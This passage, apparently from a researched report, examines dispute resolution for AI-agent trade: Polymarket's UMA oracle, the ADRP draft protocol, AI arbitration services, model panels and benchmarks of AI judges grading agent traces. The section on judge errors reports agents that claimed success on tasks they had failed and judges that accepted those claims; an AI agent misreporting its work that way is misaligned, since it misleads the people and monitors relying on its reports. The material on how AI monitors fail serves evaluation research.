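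Voters must also wait a week to withdraw their tokens. UMA reasons that if 65% of the stake backed a false outcome, the token's price would collapse before the attackers could sell. The delay protects a bet only if the attackers would lose more on their tokens than they could win on the bet.

When a dispute is about the meaning of a word, the truth may not be an obvious choice. A $345 million bet on a peace deal with Iran stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Another bet was on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold some by then but disclosed the sale on 1 June, and traders disagreed over which date counted (Crypto Valley Journal, *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*). In such cases,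 each voter has a financial reason to guess how the others will read the rules.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket, about 0.4%. The disputed events accounted for $972 million of trading. They also asked four language models to predict from the rules alone which events would end in dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although several models reproduced UMA's final rulings well. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from how events unfold. The Iran and Strategy cases suggest that wording matters too, but that a drafter may not see which word will cause trouble until an event tests it.

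UMA's voters may also have money on the result. A Wall Street Journal analysis, published in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found at least one voter with a bet on the outcome in nearly one in five disputes over the previous year. In most disputes, the ten largest holders had more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

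### When nobody has a reason to check

UMA's optimistic oracle settles 99.8% of requests without a vote. UMA says disputes are rare because the incentives always favour honesty, though disputes would also be rare if nobody were checking the proposed answers.

On 5 July 2025, the Houston Astros beat the Los Angeles Dodgers 18–1 in a baseball game. The result needed no interpretation, but Polymarket's market on the game paid out for the Dodgers. Traders lost more than $217,000, which Polymarket later refunded, according to Polymarket Guide's *Astros vs. Dodgers*. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* says the procedure assumes someone will be available to dispute a wrong proposal within two hours. Polymarket's website showed the proposed outcome and the dispute button in a section that most users overlooked.

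An outsider has little reason to watch for such mistakes. Polymarket gives a proposer who wins a dispute half of the challenger's bond. Suppose a successful challenger likewise earns half of the proposer's bond, or $375, and an unsuccessful one loses $750. A challenge is then profitable on average only if its chance of success is more than two-thirds. If one proposal in 500 is wrong, someone who checks every proposal and is always the first to challenge a wrong one earns an average of 75 cents per check.

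A fixed bond also protects large bets poorly. A trader who would gain $100,000 from a false result will profit on average by proposing it if there is more than about a 0.7% chance that nobody objects. Since August 2025, Polymarket has been able to adjust the bond size, the window length and who may propose outcomes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket's Response*.

The buyer in the invented sale has more at stake than an outsider, but it also has to pay for its check. Suppose checking 200 labels costs $40 and always reveals a bad delivery, and the buyer wins 90% of justified challenges. Finding a bad delivery is then worth

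0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 500 − 20 = $1,730.

The check pays for itself only if more than 2.3% (40/1,730) of deliveries are bad. If fewer are bad, buyers save money by not checking. But once buyers stop checking, a seller can gain $600 by skimping, so a market of honest sellers and trusting buyers is unstable.

Under these assumptions, buyers would have to check at least 27% of deliveries to deter skimping, even if the panel never ruled against an honest seller. The marketplace could choose deliveries at random and pay for the checks. At $40 each, the checks would add an average of about $11 to the cost of a $2,000 sale. Covering this with a small fee on every purchase would remove buyers' temptation to leave the checking to others.

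### ADRP

The most detailed written procedure for disputes between agents' principals is still a proposal. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) sets out the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, which covers only trade between businesses in the United States. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Individuals can submit such drafts, and this one, dated September 2026, is for information only, not a standard, and expires on 8 March 2027.

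Stone's premise is that proving what an agent did does not prove that it met the contract. ADRP therefore separates cryptographic disputes, which a program can settle from signed records, from semantic disputes, which require someone to interpret the contract. If the seller had altered its instruction to the labelling agent after signing it, the broken hash chain would prove it without an arbiter. A disagreement over whether a message that both complains and asks for a refund counts as a "complaint" is a semantic dispute. The filing party must state which kind of dispute it is bringing, and the software must check that statement against the evidence. Otherwise a party could disguise one kind as the other to get a more favourable procedure.

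Buyers and sellers can make more disputes checkable by writing tests into the order. For example, the contract could name a program that rejects the delivery if too many labels differ from test answers fixed before work started. The seller could still argue that the answers were wrong, and many orders will contain no such test. Stone developed the draft with a panel of nine agents. One estimated a 25% chance that a typical order would contain adequate tests, and another estimated 35% to 45%. Stone also states that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, depend on ambiguous terms, but cites only the company's website.

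Under ADRP, an agent may flag a problem, but only its principal, or a delegate the principal appoints, such as a compliance team, can file a claim. In the sale, the buyer's agent could report the 12% error rate, and the flag would lapse if the company did nothing for 14 days. Requiring the principal or its delegate to file stops agents from starting costly disputes on their own, but it brings back the shortage of human attention that automated oversight was meant to solve. A company whose agents placed 10,000 orders a day and flagged 1% of them would have to decide whether to file 100 claims a day.

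The seller is paid if nobody files a challenge in time. The arbiters also have a deadline. Stone's April version of *ADRP* refunded the buyer automatically if they missed it, which would have rewarded a buyer for overloading the panel. The September version has principals choose a default in advance and recommends holding the money while a new panel takes over. But one of its tables still lists a refund to the buyer, so two companies following the same draft could handle a missed deadline differently.

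Each principal names the pool of arbiters in a mandate that it signs when it deploys its agent. It can replace the mandate later, but not for deals already under way. When someone files a dispute, a verifiable random function draws the panel from the pool. Neither side can influence the draw, and both can check it afterwards. For now, the pool is a list that Stone's own company, SwarmSync, keeps. Stone leaves open whether a court would enforce the panel's decision.

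AI panels may rule only on deals up to $1,000, so the $2,000 sale would go to human arbiters. The buyer would have 14 days to file and would pay a 10% fee, or $200. The panel would have 24 hours to rule, and the loser could appeal within 48 hours for $300. The losing side would also pay the arbiters 2% of the sale, or $40. If three people shared that, each would earn about $13, which would pay for little time to read the case, although forfeited fees could add to it.

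The arbiters can release the money, refund it or split it. In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a customer who wanted Portland, Oregon, but whose order said only "Portland". The panel returns $175 to the customer and gives the other side $75. The customer also forfeits half of its $25 filing fee. A split might also suit the labelled data, since most of it is usable.

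The arbiters sign their ruling and add it to the record, which stays intact. A fixed program then converts the latest valid ruling into a payment instruction. Anyone with the record can run the program and confirm that the payment matched the ruling.

### Small claims

Filing fees discourage weak claims, but a flat fee also discourages strong claims for small amounts. Suppose filing always costs $20 and each bond is a quarter of the price, V. The buyer should challenge only if

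p > (V/4 + 20) / (V + V/4) = 0.2 + 16/V.

| Price of the sale | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 21% |
| $200 | 28% |
| $100 | 36% |
| $40 | 60% |
| $20 | 100% |

A buyer that paid less than $20 would lose money by challenging, even if it were certain to win. A seller could therefore send worthless work to 10,000 customers at $15 each and collect $150,000 without giving any of them a financial reason to challenge.

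ADRP reduces this problem by charging a percentage fee and refunding it to buyers that win. It requires no matching bond. In the $2,000 sale, a buyer that risked only the $200 fee should file if its chance of winning exceeded 200/2,200, or about 9%. That helps buyers with good claims but also lets weaker ones through. The minimum fee is $1 for cases that go to an AI panel and $50 for those that go to people, so a losing claim over a $60 job in the human tier could cost nearly as much as the job.

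Stone also suggests limiting each principal's filings to 0.5% of its transactions over the previous 30 days, to stop a rich company from harassing its rivals. Read literally, this would bar any business with fewer than 200 recent transactions from filing, including the buyer of the labels, who might have made only one.

Tomašev and colleagues would instead require some checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions, so that agents could not skip them to offer a lower price. For very small sales, a marketplace could also let one filing cover many buyers. An auditor agent that found the same fault in 10,000 deliveries could bring a single $150,000 case to a panel, when none of the customers would have filed alone.

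### Blocking actions before execution

Escrow makes payments reversible, but some actions are hard to reverse or do damage within seconds. An arbiter can also sit between the agents and whatever they control, and reject harmful actions before they take effect. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested this on O-RAN, an open design for mobile networks in which software from different suppliers can control the same radio equipment.

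The study used two agents. One tried to keep delays short for a protected group of users by reserving more radio capacity for them. The other saved energy by reducing total capacity when it seemed to be underused. The agents could not see each other's goals, so the energy agent treated the reserve as waste and removed it. Both also acted on measurements that were several seconds old, so they tended to overshoot.

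Natanzi and Tang made the agents submit each change to an arbiter, which applied three tests:

- The reserved shares must fit within the total capacity, and the protected group must keep a minimum.
- Nobody may have changed the same setting in the past eight seconds. A change took about seven seconds to show up in the agents' measurements, so this stopped them from reacting to old information.
- The change must be large enough to matter.

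If a proposal failed, the arbiter told the agent why. When proposals conflicted, it gave priority to the protected group's service. It did not need to know how either agent made its decisions.

Across five six-minute runs, the arbiter rejected 548 proposals, 98% of them because the shares would not have fit within the total. After a settling period, the total capacity varied by 0.4 blocks on average, compared with 8.4 without the arbiter. The effect on users was mixed.

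| Arrangement | Other users had too little capacity | Protected users' delay was too long |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, no agents | 0.6% of the time | 82.8% of the time |
| Agent for the protected group only | 55.0% | 81.7% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Both agents with the arbiter | 0.3% | 92.9% |

The arbiter almost eliminated the harm to other users but did not help the protected group. That group had long delays under every arrangement, partly because of the simulated radio. Fixed shares worked about as well for the other users and better for the protected ones, so the arbiter mostly undid damage the agents had caused. The test covered one simulated radio cell and two agents that followed simple rules. Natanzi and Tang have not yet tested agents that learn or use language models.

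This kind of arbiter needs no complaint, bond or challenge window, and it protects people who would never notice the problem. But every action must wait for its approval, and it must control the only route by which actions take effect. It also needs rules that a program can check in advance. In the sale, the marketplace could block a second payment for the same data, but it could not block wrong labels, because nobody can judge labels until the labelling agent has produced them.

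## How an AI arbiter reaches a ruling

Whether a label is wrong depends on what the contract means, so an arbiter in a dispute over delivered labels must be able to interpret the contract as well as check numbers. Human arbitrators follow an established process, and some organisations now use language models for parts of it.

### The steps of a ruling

The arbiter first settles on a question specific enough to decide who gets the $2,000, such as "Are more than 5% of the 10,000 labels wrong under the contract's definitions?" A vaguer question, such as "Was the delivery any good?", would let both sides argue about everything. Internet Court, a standard for disputes between AI agents, has the parties agree on the question before they trade. Under its instructions for agents, listed in the agent software directory Heurist (2026), the two sides write down a statement to test, guidelines for judging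 it and a definition of the evidence that counts.

The arbiter also has to know which terms applied. The National Law Review describes the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that hashes the terms and ties the hash to the payment. The hash can prove which text the parties used, but a court could still refuse to enforce that text, and the two sides could interpret it differently.

Next, the arbiter decides what evidence to consider and whether it is genuine. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute proceedings, has a service in which a language model drafts the ruling. Its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) limit the arbiter to the arguments and evidence the parties submit, so it cannot decide a case on a web page that neither side has seen. To authenticate the evidence in the sale, the arbiter would check the signatures and file hashes, then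 rerun the program that selected the buyer's 200 records.

Genuine evidence can still be incomplete, and models can treat a lack of evidence that something happened as proof that it didn't. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) asked three models whether the S&P 500 share index had passed 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. All ten sources they received were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three answered no, although the index had passed that level. An arbiter therefore needs a rule about who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In the sale, that would normally be the buyer, because the buyer is claiming a breach.

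The arbiter then applies the terms to the facts, chooses a remedy that the contract allows, and gives reasons. A model's stated reasons may not match what produced its answer, but they are still useful if the parties can check them. For example, if the ruling lists the 24 labels that the arbiter counted as errors, the seller can look up each one.

Finally, the arbiter reports its confidence or declines to rule. Internet Court's AI jury can find for either party or return "undetermined". The contract has to specify what happens to the money for that outcome.

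### The American Arbitration Association's service

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a tool for two-party commercial and construction disputes argued entirely in documents. Both parties must agree to use it. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards.

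The tool summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. A human arbitrator reviews the summaries and the list of issues, and the tool then analyses the issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The parties then have ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

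The association says that a human always decides the case, but its rules have both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may look for mistakes in it instead of working through the case afresh. The parties cannot tell which happened, because they see neither the draft nor the tool's analysis of the issues. Travers Smith, a law firm, suggests that parties would want to know whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. Publishing how often arbitrators do each would also help, although a high approval rate could mean either good drafts or careless review.

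The association's page reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same figures on 13 October 2025 and attributed them to early testing. The tool opened to the public on 3 November, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not produced its first award by March 2026. The savings figures therefore first came from tests, not from finished cases, and they don't show whether the awards were right.

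The buyer of the labels could not sensibly use this service. Filing a claim costs $2,500, more than the $2,000 in dispute, although the award can shift that cost to the loser. The labelling agent's owner could not join the case, because the rules exclude disputes with more than two parties. If both sides used all the time allowed, the response and submissions alone would take 40 business days.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for economies of AI agents, uses language models to draft contracts and oversee agents but leaves adjudication entirely to people, so that the models' biases do not carry over into rulings. The drawback is that every dispute has to wait for a person.

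### A single model, a model with tools, or a panel

The cheapest AI arbiter is a single model that reads only the submissions. In a dispute over labeled data, it can compare the labels with the contract's definitions, but it can't verify the buyer's account of how the buyer chose the sample. A model with tools can rerun the selection program, recalculate the hashes and have another agent relabel some records. If it finds new evidence, it should show it to both sides and let them reply.

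UMA, whose token holders settle disputed bets on Polymarket, has built OOTruthBot, an arbiter that uses tools. According to Kota, it uses code to query a data source when a question has one, and otherwise uses a model with web search. It then compares its answer with current Polymarket prices, and it can return "Too Early" if the evidence is insufficient. Each answer costs about half a cent. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one passage and about 78% in another.

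Chainlink Labs, which develops software that supplies outside data to blockchains, tested a single model that could retrieve web pages. The model correctly settled 89.3% of 1,660 finished Polymarket bets. Accuracy was 99.7% on sports but 84.3% on politics, where it is often less clear when something has happened or what counts. As Kota notes, the test did not exclude events the model might have seen in training, and every bet had more than $100,000 in trading and so probably a lot of press coverage.

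A panel asks several models and counts their votes. If three models are each right 82% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right with probability

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91.

Five such models would reach about 96%. The benefit shrinks if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

### GenLayer and Internet Court

GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses panels of this kind. According to the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, GenLayer's validators, the computers that run the network, use different AI models to vote on a dispute, and the loser of a hard case can appeal to a larger jury. GenLayer's *Building Trust Infrastructure for The AI Age* claims that this process resolves disputes "in seconds" and that contracts on the network can interpret ordinary language and consult live data.

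On 10 July 2026, a group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court as an open standard. It connects existing protocols for identifying agents, negotiating, holding money in escrow and paying, according to The Sociable (2026). If two agents disagree, the dispute goes to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA. In the hypothetical sale, Internet Court could hold the $2,000, store the agreed terms, collect the evidence and carry out the verdict.

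The account so far describes a design and its makers' ambitions. The Sociable, which discloses a commercial connection to a company in its article, quotes several of the participating companies but gives no error rate, number of completed disputes or rate of reversal on appeal. In March, the instructions for agents directed them to Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no real value. GenLayer's claimed speed is plausible, since language models can read a short file in seconds. Its accuracy is harder to judge without results from testing it on disputes that someone else has already decided carefully.

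### Agreement with Polymarket's outcomes

Wen and colleagues tried to measure this on Polymarket. Of the 558 disputed markets they found, 259 had reached a final outcome. They gave five models access to web search and asked each one how every market should resolve under Polymarket's rules. They told the models in the prompt to use only information available before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and they used its majority answer.

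| Model | Agreed with the final outcome | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The scores of the top three models differ by only four markets, which is too few to rank them. A consistent arbiter is not necessarily accurate. GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same ruling on repeated runs far more often than GPT-4o did, but its rulings matched the final outcome less often.

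Wen and colleagues conclude that models could assist with disputes by giving consistent decisions and reasons that people can audit. That may be right, but agreement of nearly 90% is limited support for it, because they measured agreement against outcomes from a process in which a few large token holders can have most of the votes. In one market, with over $200 million of trading, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. UMA's voters decided that this was not a suit, and many traders objected. A model that agreed with those traders would have been counted as wrong in the study, whether or not they were right.

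Some of the cases may also have been easy. Wen and colleagues give a typical history as "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved". On Polymarket, a first dispute leads only to a new proposal, so a market with that history may have been resolved without a vote because nobody disputed the second proposal. The study does not separate these markets from those that reached a vote.

Wen and colleagues also do not say how many of the markets resolved "yes" and how many "no". If 80% had resolved "no", a program that always answered "no" would have matched 80% of the outcomes and scored higher than both versions of GPT-4o. The best model would still have outscored the program, but by less than ten percentage points.

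Later information may also have raised the scores. The cut-off date was only an instruction, so a web search for a finished market could still return an article reporting the result. A model that found such an article would not have had to weigh any evidence. A fairer test would block every page published after the cut-off.

The models did little better than chance at predicting disputes from a market's rules. The test used 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, and even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised only 34% of the disputed ones. GPT-4o was right just 40% of the time, which is too far below half to be chance. Reversing its answers would have scored 60%, so the rules may contain some clue that GPT-4o took to mean the opposite. A marketplace could not currently rely on these models to identify contracts that need clearer wording before a sale.

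### Voting and debate on Kalshi questions

Kota's study has a clearer baseline and tighter control over the evidence. It used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market whose staff decide outcomes. All the markets had closed on or after 1 May 2025, to reduce the chance that the answers were in the models' training data. The correct answer was "no" for 59.0% of the questions. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market resolved, and every model received the same sources.

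The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the methods and GPT-4o in the results. Kota compared each model alone with two kinds of panel. In one, the models answered separately and then voted. In the other, each model read the others' answers and reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 59.0% |
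| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.4% |
| Separate answers, simple majority | 82.9% |
| Separate answers, votes weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

The best panel answered only 12 more questions correctly than the best single model, DeepSeek. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the tests reported with the results compare the panels with one another, not with DeepSeek alone. The gain was small because the models often got the same questions wrong. Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek missed.

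The voting panel was also inconsistent. In 67 of the 486 markets that supplied more than one question, it got at least one question right and at least one wrong, despite having the same evidence. In commerce, two buyers with the same complaint about the same seller could get opposite rulings.

The debating panel got about 80 more questions wrong than the simple majority vote. Kota attributes this to persuasion, in which a confident model talks another out of the right answer, but that happened too rarely to explain the gap. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 individual answers, replacing 45 right answers with wrong ones and 43 wrong answers with right ones, for a net loss of two right answers.

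Most of the gap between the debate and voting systems appeared before any model had read another's reasoning. When all three models agreed, they were right 80.2% of the time in the first round of debate and 88.3% of the time in the voting system. The first round was supposed to work the same way as separate voting, so something else may have differed, perhaps the wording of the prompts. Kota's figures are a reason to prefer the simpler voting panel until someone finds the cause, but they do not establish that debate makes arbiters worse.

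Neither study tested contracts between agents. A bet usually has a public answer and thousands of interested readers, while the evidence about a private delivery comes mostly from the two companies in dispute. Both studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### When an arbiter should decline

Kota's models had to answer yes or no even when the evidence was useless. Their disagreement still gave a warning, and so did their average confidence when they all agreed. The table uses the models' separate answers and counts average confidence above the median of 0.91 as high.

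| The three answers | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All the same, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota suggests that a system could settle the top group automatically and send the rest to people, which would leave people with more than half the questions. Kota devised and tested the rule on the same questions, so it may do less well on new ones. It would also not catch the models' 12 confident errors in the top group. Kota proposes letting each model abstain, which might expose some of these.

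How sure an arbiter should be depends on the stakes. Let c be the chance that its ruling is right, L the amount that goes to the wrong party if it is wrong, and H the cost of a human ruling. If the human is always right, the arbiter should decline when

(1 − c)L > H.

If a human ruling costs $150, an arbiter should decide a $2,000 dispute alone only if its rulings in similar cases are right at least 92.5% of the time. Only the top of the three groups in Kota's table would pass. In a $100 dispute, even a split panel's average loss of $42 would be less than a human ruling would cost. But about four in ten of the panel's rulings would be wrong, which would do little to deter a careless seller.

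The value of c has to come from past rulings that someone has checked, because the models' own confidence is a poor substitute. In split decisions, Kota's panel was right 56.5% of the time when confidence was high and 58.2% when it was lower.

### A ruling on the labels

Suppose the contract clearly says that a message which both complains and asks for a refund is a "complaint". The signatures are valid, the file's hash matches, and the agreed program reproduces the buyer's random sample of 200. The arbiter checks the 24 rejected labels against the definitions and finds that all of them are wrong. The estimated error rate is p = 24/200 = 0.12, and its 95% interval is

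p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/200) = 0.12 ± 0.045,

or about 7.5% to 16.5%. The whole interval is above the 5% limit, so the seller has broken the contract.

The seller could still dispute individual labels, but by the same formula it would have to overturn at least seven of the 24 errors to bring the lower end down to 5% or below.

The arbiter should be wary of using an AI judge to relabel the whole sample. Suppose the judge catches 90% of wrong labels but also rejects 5% of correct ones. If the true error rate were 4%, within the contract's limit, the judge would report

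0.90 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8.4%.

An honest seller could lose its payment because of the judge's mistakes. Checking a larger sample would only make the wrong figure look more certain.

Under the escrow terms, the buyer gets back its $2,000 and its bond, and the seller forfeits $500. If the contract allows other remedies, the arbiter could refund 12% of the price, or $240, but the buyer would still not know which of the 10,000 labels were wrong, and finding out would cost $2,000 at $40 per 200 labels. The arbiter could instead tell the seller to relabel every message that both complains and asks for a refund. Those messages account for 16 of the 24 errors, so relabeling them could lower the estimated error rate to 4%. A new random sample would show whether it had worked.

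The ruling changes if the buyer picked records that looked suspicious. The interval then doesn't apply to the other 9,800 labels. The buyer has proved 24 errors, but the contract allows 500. The arbiter should draw a new sample with the agreed program before it rules for either side.

Suppose the new sample contains 12 errors, or 6%. The interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.3%, so the buyer has not shown a breach with 95% confidence. Yet the true rate is probably above 5%, which could be enough under the "more likely than not" standard that many civil courts use. The contract should therefore name the standard of proof. If the rate stayed at 6%, the arbiter would need to check about 2,200 records, at a cost of about $440, to put the whole interval above 5%.

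If the contract never defined an error, the ruling depends on whether the 16 mixed messages count as errors. If they don't, the buyer has found eight errors in 200, an estimated rate of 4%, and has not proven a breach. The arbiter could look for other evidence of what the parties meant, such as labelled examples they exchanged before the sale. It could also apply the common contract-law rule of reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which here is the buyer.

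If none of this settles the meaning, the arbiter should return "undetermined" and leave the money in escrow until a person can decide. A panel of models might still vote unanimously for the buyer because they would all label a mixed message a "complaint", but the seller could fairly object that it never agreed to that way of labeling messages.

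## How accurately AI judges assess agents' conduct

An arbiter that understands a contract can still rule for the wrong side if it misreads what an agent did. Auditors can misread an agent's conduct too. Researchers have measured how often AI judges assess agents correctly, mostly when the agents do everyday tasks such as shopping online or editing a spreadsheet.

To test a judge, researchers collect traces of agents attempting tasks and ask people who know those tasks to label each trace, usually as a success or a failure. The judge labels the same traces without seeing the human labels, and the researchers compare the two sets.

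A judge can pass failed work or reject good work. In the invented sale, the first mistake would cost the buyer its $2,000, and the second would cost the seller its payment and bond. Instead of these two error rates, many papers report precision and recall for detecting successes, whereas an auditor looks for breaches. In these papers, a precision of 70% means that 30% of the work the judge passed had failed.

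### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest score is the share of traces on which the judge and people agree, but a poor judge can score well if most cases are of one kind. For example, in *MM-ToolSandBox*, an Apple study by Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), language models acted as both the agents and the simulated users they helped. An AI judge assessed whether each simulated user had behaved plausibly, and a human expert labelled 100 of the same conversations.

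| | Judge: plausible | Judge: implausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: plausible | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Expert: implausible | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agreed on 77 of 100 conversations. A program that always answered "plausible" would have agreed with the expert on 90. The judge identified only four of the ten users the expert considered implausible.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

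κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the judge had handed out the same number of each answer at random. In this case, p_e is 0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21 = 0.732, so

κ = (0.77 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732) ≈ 0.14.

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The program that always answers "plausible" would score 0.

Kappa still depends on the mix of cases. A judge that is right about 90% of good work and 90% of bad work has a κ of 0.80 if half the work is bad, 0.59 if a tenth is bad, and 0.14 if only 1% is bad. A judge's κ is therefore likely to be lower in a marketplace where most deliveries are good than on a balanced benchmark. Its separate error rates on good and bad work are more useful for prediction, although they too will change if bad work is harder to spot in the market than in the benchmark.

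### Judging success and failure

Ma and colleagues also tested how well judges assess the agents themselves. The agents had to take information from photographs, documents and screenshots and use it, for example to fill a shopping cart. Three experts independently labelled 100 traces, using the same instructions, completion criteria and list of database changes as the judges. On average, two experts agreed on 89% of the traces (κ = 0.78). By majority vote, the experts passed 44 traces and failed 56.

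| Judge | Agreement with experts | κ | Failed work it passed | Good work it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 87% | 0.74 | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 3.6% | 40.9% |

The top two judges agreed with the experts about equally often but made opposite mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only two of the 56 failures but rejected 12 of the 44 successes. Ma and colleagues chose it as their main judge because they would rather underestimate the agents than overestimate them. That choice would be harder to defend in a marketplace, where each wrongful rejection takes money from an honest seller. The sample is also small, so two errors in 56 are consistent with a true error rate for failures anywhere from below 1% to about 12%.

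The results of an older and larger study seem less encouraging. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 traces of agents using websites, including shops, forums and business software. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts labelled the traces, and 12 AI judges then assessed 1,106 of them. The most precise judge, GPT-4o, reached a precision of 69.8%. Lù and colleagues concluded that AI judges were not yet a reliable way to measure what agents can do.

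That precision is low partly because the agents failed at about 73% of the tasks, which gave the judges many chances to pass bad work. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o passed about 13% of the failed traces and rejected 17% of the good ones, for a κ of about 0.66. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well in Ma and colleagues' study. This similarity shows that comparing a precision from one benchmark with an agreement rate from another can be misleading. It doesn't show that judges have stopped improving, because the two studies used different tasks.

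The highest accuracy comes from phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 traces of agents operating 68 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the traces, with two to four students on each, and judged 53% successful. The paper tests six judging methods with each of five models: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest.

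Pairs of annotators agreed on only 88.4% of the phone traces, but the best judge may not have been better than a person. The annotators discussed their disagreements before choosing the final labels, so those labels are probably more reliable than any one annotator's first answer.

The newest judges in these studies are GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5. OpenAI has released newer models since then, and they may well do better.

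### Why judges get it wrong

Many mistakes arise because the judge accepts the agent's account of what it did. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but claimed it had found the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated this in its reasoning. Ma and colleagues told their judges to trust tool results and database records but not the agent's own statements, which may help explain why two of those judges approved so little failed work.

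AI judges can also make mistakes because they see too little of an agent's run. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini was right 76.4% of the time with a method that showed it only the final screen, and 90.8% of the time with one that showed it up to 48 screenshots from the whole run. The two methods also used different instructions, so the screenshots may not explain the whole gap. More screenshots did not always help, since 16 fairly sharp ones gave 91.2% accuracy and 192 very small ones gave 86.6% with about the same amount of computation.

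The choice of model affects whether a judge's errors hurt the buyer or the seller. Wang and colleagues examined the traces that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such traces, and in 30 of them the methods had rejected good work, often because they relied too heavily on the last screen. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78, and in 71 of them the methods had accepted failed work. A buyer that understood this would ask for the stricter model and a seller for the more lenient one, so their contract should name the model before a dispute arises.

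Even when an AI judge assesses an agent correctly, the system can record the wrong verdict. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a particular mathematics paper and rename its file, but read 51 papers and renamed none. The judge noticed that the required file did not exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, yet the system recorded a pass. The judge may have run out of space before giving its final answer, or the software may have picked up an earlier one. A marketplace should therefore check that the payment instruction matches the written ruling before transferring any money.

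### Do tools help?

Most of these judges could only read what researchers gave them. AJ-Bench tests judges that can also gather evidence by opening files, querying databases, operating office software or visiting web pages. It contains 516 traces from 155 tasks. For the file, database and office tasks, Shi and colleagues replayed each agent's actions to recreate the final state for the judge to inspect.

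They score judges by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1. A cheaper model with tools can therefore compete with a stronger one without them, though it doesn't always score higher. In a smaller test, tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks from 69.8 to 62.7.

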